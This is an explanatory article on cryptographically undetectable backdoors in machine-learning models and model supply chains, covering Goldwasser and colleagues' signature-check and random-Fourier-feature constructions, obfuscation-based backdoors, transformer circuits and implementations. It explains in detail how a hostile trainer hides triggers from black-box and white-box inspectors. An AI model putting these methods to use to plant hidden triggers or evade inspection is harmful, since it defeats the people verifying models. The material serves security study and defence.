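# Tampered training pipelines and model supply chains: where the proofs of undetectable backdoors apply

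## Training pipelines, backdoors and what it means to verify a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a body of data. For a large language model, the result is a file of billions of numbers that no one can read the way a programmer reads source code. Someone can therefore hide a backdoor in the model, which is a mechanism that changes the model's behavior only when an input contains a secret feature, called the trigger.

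For years, each new method of detecting backdoors was met by a new attack that evaded it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will reveal, in some cases even when the tester has every weight. The implications for someone who downloads a model depend on who trained it and who handled it afterwards.

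### One model, from web pages to a download

A model's training pipeline is the data, code, random numbers, software, machines and people that produce its weights. Most large developers describe their pipelines only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of its language models in enough detail that a reader can follow the 32-billion-weight model from start to finish.

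Training starts with text, most of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team began with 252.6 billion documents and cut them to 9.7 billion by filtering and removing duplicates. Web pages make up 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main training mix, and academic PDFs and code from GitHub make up most of the rest. So the earliest contributors to the model are strangers who published web pages or code that passed the filters. Other companies' models also shaped the data. Google's Gemma 3 sorted the PDFs so that the team could remove those with personal information, and a later data mix includes chains of reasoning that Gemini and several other models wrote.

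Pretraining comes next. At each step the software feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The 32-billion-weight model went through about 650,000 of these steps, with about eight million tokens in each batch. This took roughly 44 days, including restarts after crashes, first on 512 graphics processors and then on 1,024. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, and a restarted run begins from whatever the checkpoint holds. The people who can affect the model at this stage are the engineers who wrote the training code, the outside programmers whose libraries that code calls, and the staff who keep the machines running. Ettinger and colleagues credit a handful of people by name with setting up and supporting the computing infrastructure.

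After pretraining, the team ran a shorter "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of selected data. They ran it twice, with the data in two different random orders, and averaged the two sets of weights. Both runs followed the same recipe without tampering but produced different weights, so anyone who later wants to check a model has no single correct file to compare it with. A final stage on long documents completed the base model, the general term for a model that others train further.

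That further training is called fine-tuning, and it consists of more steps of the same kind on a smaller, more specific set of data. The Olmo team fine-tuned the model first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check. They ran these stages several times with different settings and chose among the results. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses a definition in which a stage is any identifiable step that substantively changes the model. By that definition, the finished reasoning model went through six stages in about 56 days before anyone outside the institute could download it.

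Even a careful team can lose track of what went into a training stage. Apertus is a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that they built the second generation by resuming training from the finished checkpoints of the first, and that they discarded their first attempt at the smaller model. Its learning rate was too high, and its text mixture had silently lost the good English web pages, the mathematics and the code. The files were scattered across personal directories with no single manifest, so the launch scripts included only some of them. These were accidents, and the model's scores on text fell and did not recover. A deliberate backdoor would be harder to notice because an attacker would take care to keep those scores unchanged.

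### After release

The model then moves through its supply chain, the path from first training to the user. Olmo and Apertus were both released on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. They are more open than most models because their developers published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. Open-weight models are more common. Their developers publish the weights but usually keep the training data and logs private. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 14% came with a statement of their training data.

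Many people download models that someone other than the original developer has altered. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the Hugging Face hub and traced family trees from base models to their fine-tuned descendants. Some people fine-tune all the weights. Others leave the base model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the user loads on top. Others do no training and average the weights of several existing models. According to *Model Merging* (2026), such merges make up roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models that have been altered at least twice since their original release, whether by one party or several.

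Between the last fine-tuner and the user, a converter may rewrite the file in another format, and a host may run the model on their own machines and sell access to it. A user who runs the model at home can at least identify exactly which file they have. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on adapting models to regional varieties of a language, lists in an appendix the snapshot hash of each checkpoint it used. The hash is a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version, so a second researcher can use it to confirm that they have the same weights. But if someone had tampered with the weights before the upload, both researchers would have the tampered version.

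### The bank and its loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues use a much smaller model to explain the problem. A bank wants a classifier that reads a loan application (name, age, income, address, amount) and answers yes or no. It hires an outside company, which the paper calls Snoogle, to train the classifier. The bank has kept some past applications aside, so it can run the finished classifier on those and count the mistakes. This tests accuracy well, so Snoogle would find it hard to pass off an inaccurate classifier as a good one.

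Suppose, though, that Snoogle has built a backdoor into the classifier. It can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. A secret backdoor key lets its holder work out the right change, or trigger, for each application. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would have turned down.

The bank's test will almost certainly miss the backdoor. If the classifier gets 10,000 held-out applications right, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate on similar applications is below about 3 in 10,000. But triggers can be far rarer than that. If a trigger appeared by chance in one application in a billion, a million random tests would miss every instance with probability 0.999, and a backdoor designer can make chance triggers much rarer still.

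A more suspicious bank might search for the alterations themselves by changing a few digits in an application and checking whether the answer flips. But classifiers without a backdoor fail this test too, because small changes that cause mistakes, known as adversarial examples, also turn up in ordinary networks. *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) for an MIT course, gives a reason to expect them. Suppose inputs are 10,000 bits long and all equally likely, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. A theorem of Talagrand's on high-dimensional spaces then implies that about 99% of all inputs lie within 300 bit-flips of a mistake. Real loan applications are not uniformly random strings, so this figure does not apply to them, but the bank would still learn little about Snoogle's honesty from finding a fragile input.

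Anyone who finds a natural adversarial example can use it, but only the holder of the key can use a planted backdoor. The backdoor can also work on every input and with a much smaller change. For inputs with *d* coordinates, the backdoor built by Goldwasser and colleagues requires a change of about *d* to the power ε, where ε is a positive number as small as the attacker likes, while a natural adversarial example requires roughly the square root of *d*. These differences don't help a bank that has no key and doesn't know where to look.

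### What an efficient inspector can tell apart

A claim that a backdoor is undetectable must specify who is trying to detect it and what the backdoored model is compared with. In the proofs, an inspector, called a "distinguisher", receives a model and must decide whether it is clean or backdoored. Honest training is random, as the two midtraining runs of Olmo 3 show, so "clean" refers to a reference distribution, which covers all the models the honest procedure might have produced, each with its probability. The hostile trainer, who produces the model and wants the backdoor to stay hidden, also has a distribution of possible models. The backdoor is undetectable if the inspector cannot tell which of the two distributions a model was drawn from.

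An inspector with unlimited computing power could in principle try every input or every possible key, so the proofs only consider efficient inspectors. An inspection is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, written *n*. The inspector may also make random choices. With *n* = 1,000, a test that takes *n*³ steps needs a billion of them, which a laptop can do in seconds, while a test that takes 2 to the power *n* steps would take longer than the age of the universe on any computer. This definition is only a rough guide to what is practical, since a running time of *n*¹⁰⁰ also counts as efficient but is far too slow to use. For a real model of fixed size, the relevant measure is the number of steps the best known attack on the backdoor would take, which the trainer can increase by choosing a longer key.

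Total variation distance measures how different two distributions are for an inspector with no such limits. It is the largest gap, over all yes-or-no tests, between the probability of a "yes" under one distribution and under the other. For distributions *P* and *Q* over a finite set, it equals ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|. If a fair coin decides which kind of model the inspector receives, the inspector's best guess is right with probability ½ plus half the distance, so it is no better than chance at distance 0 and always right at distance 1.

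Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if that distance is negligible, meaning that as *n* grows it eventually drops below 1 divided by any polynomial in *n*. No amount of computing power then helps. Computational indistinguishability asks for less. Here the gap

|Pr[*A*(*P*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*Q*) = 1]|

has to be negligible only for every efficient test *A*. Some slow test may still separate the two distributions perfectly.

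The random number generators used in encryption software illustrate the difference between the two notions. Such a generator stretches a secret 128-bit seed into, for example, a million bits that look random. It has at most 2^128 possible outputs, a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings, so the total variation distance between its output and true randomness is almost exactly 1. Someone who could try every seed could tell the two apart, but nobody knows a feasible method, and much of internet security relies on the belief that none exists.

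The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are hidden in the same way. The model's behaviour or weights contain the information that would reveal them, but the inspector has no feasible way to extract it. In the weaker, black-box version of the claim, the inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In the white-box version, the inspector has all the weights and still fails to detect the backdoor. The next two sections set out the formal game and the constructions behind each version.

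Such a guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. Cryptographers widely believe they are, but have not proved it. A fast algorithm for the problem a backdoor relies on would make that backdoor detectable.

### A worst case that needs a villain

The theorems show that there is a way to train a model with a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect. They are worst-case results about a trainer who sets out to deceive, knows the cryptography and controls the relevant part of the process. They give no estimate of how many models in circulation contain a backdoor. It is disputed whether they imply anything about a network that an honest team trained in the ordinary way, because such a team does not take the steps that the proofs describe.

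Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a planted backdoor. This applies to the bank, since Snoogle did all the training and the bank has no particular reason to trust it. A model like Olmo 3 is a harder case, because its developer may be honest and the model may still have passed through other hands, from the operators of the cluster to the last fine-tuner on the hub. An attacker also doesn't need to control the whole pipeline. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues define the backdooring adversary as someone who can modify one or more of the training data, the randomness that the training algorithm uses, the algorithm itself, and the finished model. The proofs therefore apply wherever someone in the pipeline has enough of those powers and a reason to use them. What follows covers who that could be in practice and what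 evidence would allow a user to rule them out.

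## The game between trainer and inspector, and the backdoor built from a digital signature

To judge whether Snoogle cheated, the bank needs a description of honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the honest procedure Train. It takes labelled examples from a data distribution *D* (for the bank, past applications with the right decisions) and a number *n*, the security parameter, which sets how hard the cryptography will be to break. It runs in polynomial time and returns a classifier *h* that assigns +1 or −1 to every input.

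A backdoor consists of two further algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. The hostile trainer runs Backdoor in place of Train, on the same data, and gets a classifier *g* and a backdoor key. Anyone with the key can run Activate on an input *x* to get a nearby input *x*′ for which

*g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*).

"Nearby" means the distance between *x* and *x*′ stays below a limit fixed in advance. For models that return a score between −1 and 1 instead of a yes or no, Activate also takes a target, so the key-holder can choose which end of the scale the score moves to.

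Undetectability is then a game in which an inspector without the key receives a model and guesses whether Train or Backdoor produced it. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, every efficient inspector *A* has only a negligible advantage:

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*g*) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*).

Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker version of this game, besides the black-box and white-box ones, in which the inspector learns only averages over the data, such as the error rate. A bank that runs only its held-out test is roughly in that position.

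An undetectable backdoor has to preserve everything an efficient inspector could measure. If Train returns accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, or the inspector could tell them apart by counting mistakes. But Backdoor need not preserve robustness. Even if a perfect version of Train returned classifiers with no adversarial examples, Backdoor could return classifiers in which every input had one, and no efficient inspector could tell the two kinds apart. Testing only the finished model therefore can't certify its robustness when the trainer may be hostile.

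### What "there exists" commits the theorem to

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues rests on a standard cryptographic assumption, the existence of one-way functions. Given that, the claim about detection has this form:

For every Train, there is a pair (Backdoor, Activate) such that, for every data distribution *D*, every efficient black-box inspector *A* has negligible advantage.

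"For every Train" includes training methods that nobody has invented yet, because the construction doesn't depend on how Train works. It runs Train as usual and then adds the backdoor to the resulting classifier. An attacker who obtains a finished classifier can therefore backdoor it without seeing the training data.

The "there exists" claim is much narrower. The theorem supplies one malicious procedure, which somebody has to choose to run, and gives no information about what Train tends to produce. A bank that trained its own classifier honestly could accept the whole proof and have no new reason to suspect its model. A claim about honestly trained networks would need a theorem about the typical output of Train.

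The theorem does not imply that every backdoor is undetectable. Many attackers plant backdoors by adding mislabelled examples with a fixed pattern to the training data. A detector that caught nearly all of those would not contradict the proof, because the attacker in the theorem uses a better method.

The order of the last two parts also matters. The inspector comes after Backdoor in the statement, so the guarantee holds even against an inspector who knows exactly how Backdoor works and lacks only the key. The bank can read the paper and design its tests around this attack, and its queries will still fail to detect the backdoor.

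### Signatures that anyone can check and only one party can make

The added part is a digital signature check. A signature scheme has three algorithms. Gen creates a secret signing key and a public verification key. Sign uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message. Verify takes the public key, a message and a claimed signature, and accepts or rejects. For example, a phone manufacturer signs each software update, and the phone holds the verification key and refuses any update that fails the check. A thief who takes the phone apart can read the verification key but still can't sign a fake update.

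A forger gets the verification key and can request signatures on any messages they choose. The signature scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger still has only a negligible chance of producing a new message-signature pair that passes verification. A different valid signature on a message the owner has already signed also counts as a forgery.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because a computer can quickly multiply thousand-digit primes, but no one knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. By 1990, cryptographers had proved that any one-way function is enough to build a secure signature scheme. Any secure signature scheme also implies that one-way functions exist, so anyone who avoids the theorem's conclusion by denying that they exist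 must also deny that secure digital signatures are possible.

### A secret check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler check that needs no cryptography. The attacker divides the coordinates of the input into *n* blocks and chooses a secret string of *n* bits. For each block, the check counts the coordinates that are zero or positive and records whether the count is odd or even. It passes if the *n* results match the secret string. A switch then outputs the classifier's own answer if the check fails and the attacker's if it passes.

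For any fixed input, each block matches a randomly chosen secret bit with probability ½, so the whole check passes with probability 2^−*n*. But someone who knows the secret can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate in each block.

With *n* = 128, the chance that a random input passes is 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39. If the bank ran a trillion random tests, it would set off the check with probability

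10^12 × 2^−128 ≈ 3 × 10^−27,

or about 3 in 10^27. A trillion tests every second since the Big Bang would only raise that to about one in a billion.

How well this backdoor stays hidden depends on the length of the secret. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) describes a teaching version built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with a small network that sorts dots on a plane into blue and orange. Its checksum has only 256 possible values. When the secret value was set to 113, 13 ordinary test points matched it by accident and changed colour, which anyone with a labelled test set would notice.

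A long secret string already defeats an inspector who can only submit inputs, by the same arithmetic. But it is easy to steal. Someone who collects enough triggered inputs can work out the string, and someone who opens the model can read it. Replacing the checksum with a signature check solves this, because the model then contains only the verification key.

The construction treats each input as three parts, *x* = (*w*, *y*, *σ*). The first part, *w*, is most of the application. The second is a single bit *y*, and *σ* is a stretch of *n* bits long enough to hold a signature. In an ordinary application, *y* and *σ* are just more data. The backdoored model computes

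*g*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)^*y* if Verify accepts *σ* as a signature on (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

The signing key is the backdoor key. To get an application approved, Snoogle sets *y* to 0, signs (*w*, *y*) and writes the signature into the last *n* positions. The model then outputs +1 whatever the application contains. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits. Each application needs its own signature because the signature depends on *w*.

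The input must be long enough to hold a signature. Ed25519, a widely used scheme with short signatures, needs 512 bits, far more than the last few digits of a loan amount can hold. A form with five short fields would be a poor place to hide a signature, but a scanned document or a photograph has plenty of room.

### Why queries can't find it

The models *h* and *g* give the same answer to every input that doesn't contain a valid signature. An inspector who only submits inputs will therefore see no difference until one of them contains a valid signature, so the inspector's advantage is at most the probability of submitting one.

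Suppose some efficient inspector could do this with noticeable probability. A forger could then use the inspector to forge a signature. The forger has the verification key, so they can train *h*, add the check to get *g*, and answer the inspector's queries themselves. They run Verify on each query, and when one passes, they have a valid signature that the owner of the signing key never made. No efficient forger can succeed except with negligible probability, so no efficient inspector can either.

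This argument is stronger than the calculation about a trillion tests, because a real inspector would not choose inputs at random. They might start from approved applications, use the model's scores to search for an input that changes its answer, or adapt each query to the last reply. The proof covers every such strategy, including ones that nobody has thought of. It also covers a bank that owns the clean classifier *h* and compares it with the backdoored one, since finding a single input on which they disagree would amount to forging a signature.

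### What a captured trigger gives away

Snoogle sells its service to customers, so altered applications will circulate. A customer might study one to work out how to alter a friend's application for free. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

The definition compares two people who both have the full model. The first can also ask the key-holder to add the trigger to a polynomial number of inputs. Either person succeeds by producing two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, but the first may not reuse a triggered input they received. The comparison is necessary because ordinary classifiers also have adversarial examples, and a person might find one without help. A backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient strategy that uses triggered inputs, there is an efficient strategy without them that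 does almost as well.

For the signature backdoor, the person without examples can make substitutes. They generate a new pair of keys, put the new verification key into their copy of the model, and use the new signing key to produce as many triggered inputs as they need. They then apply the strategy of the person with examples to this altered copy. Because signatures are unforgeable, the result contains no new valid signature, so any pair of inputs found this way must exploit a weakness of the original classifier and also works on the original model.

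This protects Snoogle's business but also hampers an investigation. If the bank seizes ten altered applications, it can resubmit them and watch the model approve them, but it can't study the backdoor by activating it on a new application of its own choosing.

A captured trigger can still be evidence of a backdoor, even if the backdoor is non-replicable. The inspector in the undetectability game sees no triggered inputs, so its guarantee doesn't cover an inspector who has one. If Train reliably produces classifiers without adversarial examples, one altered application and its original are enough to expose Snoogle when they get opposite answers.

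Other backdoors are much easier to copy. In a second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, which is hidden from inspectors who have the full weights, the key-holder adds the same vector to every input. Anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The basic trigger in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) has a similar problem, which the paper uses signatures to address. Without them, an observer who saw a single trigger value could create many more.

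### Anyone who reads the network can see the check

The signature backdoor is only black-box undetectable. An inspector who opens the model will find a part that verifies signatures, and ordinary training on loan applications doesn't produce such a part. Goldwasser and colleagues say they don't try to hide this part from someone who can read the model.

Once the bank has found the check, it can remove it. It can also extract the verification key and use it to recognise triggered applications as they arrive, since anyone with that key can run Verify. But the bank can't produce a triggered application, because that requires the signing key, which was never in the model.

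Finding the signature check might take some work in practice. A neural network can compute anything a circuit of logic gates can, so an attacker can build the check into the network instead of adding a separate program. Goldwasser and colleagues describe signature schemes whose verification fits into four network layers, so adding one to a network with at least four layers doesn't make it deeper. They expect the result to look more natural than a general-purpose signature check, but they couldn't prove that it is undetectable to someone reading the weights.

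Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, put a cryptographic check inside a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A defender with all the weights still can't trigger the backdoor, so tests before deployment can't reveal the behaviour it controls. Draguns and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their backdoors are "not completely undetectable in white-box settings", and claim only that they can be harder to detect than some earlier designs.

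So the theorem does not protect an attacker whose victim reads the weights competently. If the victim only trains the model further, the signature check may keep working. The next section covers constructions that do protect the attacker when the victim reads the weights, the most recent of them in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

### When the inputs are not bits

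Building the check out of ordinary network parts raises another problem. Signature schemes operate on bits, but a neural network accepts real numbers. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues uses inputs made of zeros and ones, and they suggest extending it by letting the sign of each real number stand for a bit. In his slides for *Deep Neural Cryptography*, joint work with three colleagues, Shamir objects that this leaves out the interesting case, in which someone feeds the network a "bit" of 0.3 or −7.

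He demonstrates the difference with a unit that outputs 1 for one secret combination of *n* bits and 0 for all others. An attacker who can submit only zeros and ones may need about 2^*n* attempts to find the combination. But the unit is a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so its output also varies continuously between the combinations. An attacker who can submit other numbers can set every input to 0.5 and then raise one input at a time by *n*. The output is positive exactly when the corresponding secret bit is 1, so finding a 128-bit secret takes 128 queries.

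A signature check has no secret inside it for an attacker to extract, so this attack doesn't break the construction. But a string of real numbers might pass the check without corresponding to any valid signature. Shamir gives no example of such a forgery, but notes that security on bits doesn't rule one out. The objection depends on the kind of network. Goldwasser and colleagues use hard-threshold units, which remove the problem at the first layer by turning any number into an exact 0 or 1. Modern networks mostly use ReLUs or similar smooth units, which can't compute a perfect threshold.

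The full paper, *Deep Neural Cryptography* by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), describes a repair that needs only a few extra layers. It maps clearly low inputs to 0 and clearly high inputs to 1, and forces the output to zero if any input falls in between. According to Shamir, any real-valued forgery against a signature check protected this way would yield an ordinary forgery on bits.

That proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, broke a protected implementation of AES, a standard encryption method, by finding an input value that the repair fails to round to a bit. They recovered the 128-bit secret key with 128 queries in each of four common number formats. A further limit on the inputs blocks their attack, but they leave open whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure on real hardware.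 Their result shows that a proof about bits can fail once an attacker builds the check from network units, and that an attacker would have to get these details right. It doesn't show that the signature backdoor is detectable, because their target was a cipher with a secret key.

### An image classifier with a signature check

An attacker can avoid this difficulty by running the signature check as ordinary code next to the network. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) does this for image classification, pairing a standard network, ResNet-18, with a separate verifier. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker writes a short message and its signature into the least significant bits of certain pixels, which changes the colours too little for a person to see. The verifier reads those bits from each image and, if the signature is valid, replaces the network's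 answer with a wrong one.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs. For each dataset, the first row shows the clean network's accuracy on normal images, and the other rows show how the backdoored system behaved on altered images.

| Images | Model and input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean model, normal images | 92.26% |
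| CIFAR-10 | Backdoored, signature in the wrong place | 92.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoored, valid signature | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | Clean model, normal images | 80.11% |
| ImageNet | Backdoored, signature in the wrong place | 80.11% |
| ImageNet | Backdoored, valid signature | 1.03% |

The numbers confirm that the code works as designed. Ngo and colleagues rely on the proof for undetectability and didn't test whether inspectors could find the backdoor.

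The size of the input limited which signature schemes could be used, as it would for the bank. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, or 512 bits, and fits in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, needs 2,420 bytes, or about 19,000 bits, so Ngo and colleagues could use it only on the larger ImageNet pictures.

The backdoor also slowed the model. With Dilithium2, reading the message and signature out of an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as ordinary classification with ResNet-18. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect better code to reduce it. In the black-box game, the inspector sees only the model's answers and cannot time them. But the procedure extracts a signature from every image, including ordinary ones, so a customer who knew how fast ResNet-18 normally runs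 might well become suspicious.

The trigger is also fragile. If the attacker misplaces the hidden data by one pixel, the backdoor does not activate. Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker's image reaches the system unprocessed, but a service that resized or recompressed its uploads would probably destroy most triggers, even if its operator didn't know about them. An attacker could respond with error-correcting codes, which let a reader recover a message after some damage. Goldwasser and colleagues note that slightly modifying their construction in this way would make it less brittle, though the hidden data would then take up even more room.

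The same mechanism has a legitimate use in proving ownership of a model. Ngo and colleagues also let the owner hold the signing key and show that the model responds to signed inputs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a proof of authorship that anyone can check with two queries.

Ngo and colleagues imagine an attack on a customer who sends data to an outside trainer and receives the finished classifier back. But that customer can inspect the classifier as well as query it, and would find a decoder and a signature verifier beside the network. The attack suits a trainer who also hosts the model and lets customers reach it only through an interface.

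## Backdoors that survive full inspection of the weights: what is proved for which networks

Inspecting the weights would expose the signature check, so a backdoor that survives inspection has to consist of things that honest training also produces. Goldwasser and colleagues hide their white-box backdoors in the random numbers that every training run uses.

### Choosing the random numbers

Their main construction concerns random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer. The first-layer weights come from a random number generator and never change, and training sets only the output weights. The finished classifier is

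*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) ),

where the sum runs over the hidden units. Each *g*ᵢ is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), one for each coordinate of the input. The inner product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The number *b*ᵢ is a random shift, and *w*ᵢ is a trained output weight.

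A dishonest Snoogle runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws the *g*ᵢ from a different distribution. It picks a secret vector *k*, the backdoor key, and makes every ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ fall very close to a half-integer such as −2.5 or 7.5. Adding *k* to an input then shifts the phase of every cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn. The whole turns have no effect, and the half turn reverses the cosine's sign.

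Suppose one unit has ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ = 0.1, so its cosine is cos(2π × 0.1) ≈ 0.81. If ⟨*g*ᵢ, *k*⟩ = 7.5, the altered input gives cos(2π × 7.6) ≈ −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and a rejected application becomes an approved one. This happens whatever the output weights are, so the result covers any method of training them, including methods meant to guarantee robustness.

The tampered vectors also have to look like ordinary normal draws. Here the proof relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Someone receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), in which *y* is a vector of standard normal draws and *z* is a number between 0 and 1. Either every *z* is random and unrelated to *y*, or

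*z* = γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1),

where *s* is a secret direction, γ is a fixed scale factor, *e* is a little random noise, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to decide which. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that this is as hard as finding approximately short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problem.

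Snoogle's vectors are distributed like those *y* whose *z* is close to ½. They lie in thin parallel layers, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are obvious along the secret direction, but from almost any other direction the vectors form the same round cloud as honest draws, and there are far too many directions to try. An inspector who could reliably spot the layers could also solve CLWE. So if lattice problems are hard, no efficient inspector can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

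Snoogle needs to control only the random number generator. A suspicious bank could demand a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and Snoogle could truthfully supply one. To rule out this backdoor, the bank would also have to certify the random numbers, which the section on checking a training run discusses.

The theorem applies only to networks whose first-layer weights stay as the generator drew them. In most networks, ordinary training by gradient descent changes those weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting values could survive such training. They show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer and some redundancy, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. But every gradient in such a network is exactly zero, which an inspector could discover with a single training step.

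### The same attack in ordinary Python

The 2022 paper gives algorithms and proofs for this attack but no code. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with the Python libraries numpy and scipy. They had to work out some steps themselves, including an exact formula for drawing the tampered vectors. They ran statistical tests on the weights and on the models' answers, varying the share of input coordinates that the key touches, and found no evidence of a difference from clean models.

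Those tests can't confirm the security claim, because a distribution can pass standard statistical tests and still be broken by a good attack on the underlying lattice problem. Collins and colleagues did not try to reproduce the hardness proof. Their work does show that defenders can't count on the attack requiring specialist cryptographic software.

### A direction with slightly too much variance

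The second white-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The first-layer weights are again random and untrained. The output depends on whether the hidden units' combined activity exceeds a threshold.

In the honest network, each weight vector *g*ᵢ comes from the normal distribution *N*(0, *I*), which has variance 1 in every direction. Snoogle draws it from

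*N*(0, *I* + θ*vv*ᵀ)

instead. Here *v* is a secret direction of length 1 that involves only a few coordinates, and the variance along it is 1 + θ. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds a multiple of *v* to the input. This spreads out the values that reach the hidden units, more than it would in an honest network. Since the units discard negative values and keep positive ones, a wider spread raises their total and can carry it over the threshold. The cosine key reverses any answer, while this one only pushes the output up, which is enough if "up" means that the bank approves the loan.

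Detecting the secret direction is a version of sparse principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which data vary most, and sparse PCA looks for such a direction that involves few coordinates. Someone with unlimited time could try every small set of coordinates, but for suitable values of θ nobody knows a fast method.

The evidence that no fast test for sparse PCA exists in the relevant range comes from another problem, planted clique. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people know each other, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have fewer than 40 members. If someone then secretly introduces 100 of these people to one another, checking every possible group would reveal them, but no known efficient algorithm finds them. Researchers have shown that a fast test for sparse PCA in the relevant range would give a fast test for planted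 cliques.

This is a weaker foundation than the lattice problem, and the guarantee is weaker too. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the inspector's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, so it may shrink very slowly. For example, an advantage of 1/log₂(layer width) would satisfy the theorem, and that is still 1/12 for a layer 4,096 units wide. Eggen and colleagues also doubt that the network is useful, because its ability to learn depends on tuning a single threshold.

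### When honest models are unreadable too

Both constructions need a very simple network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis and colleagues, removes that limit by changing what an honest model looks like.

An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient inspector can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", a developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and turns the result back into a network for release. They argue that a company might do this to protect its methods and training data.

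The obfuscation guarantee doesn't apply directly to a clean model and a backdoored one, because their outputs differ on some inputs. Cryptographers have a standard way around this, which uses a random number generator like those in encryption software to stretch a short seed into a longer string. The first step adds a check to a clean network that fires only if part of the input is a seed for one particular target string. If the target is truly random, it almost certainly has no seed, so the check never fires, the network computes the same function as before, and obfuscation hides the check. The second step replaces the target with the generator's output on a secret seed. No efficient inspector can tell this string from a random one, but anyone who knows the seed can trigger the check. Since neither step is detectable, the whole change is undetectable too.

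By this theorem, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can backdoor a network trained by any method and then obfuscated. The backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues had left open.

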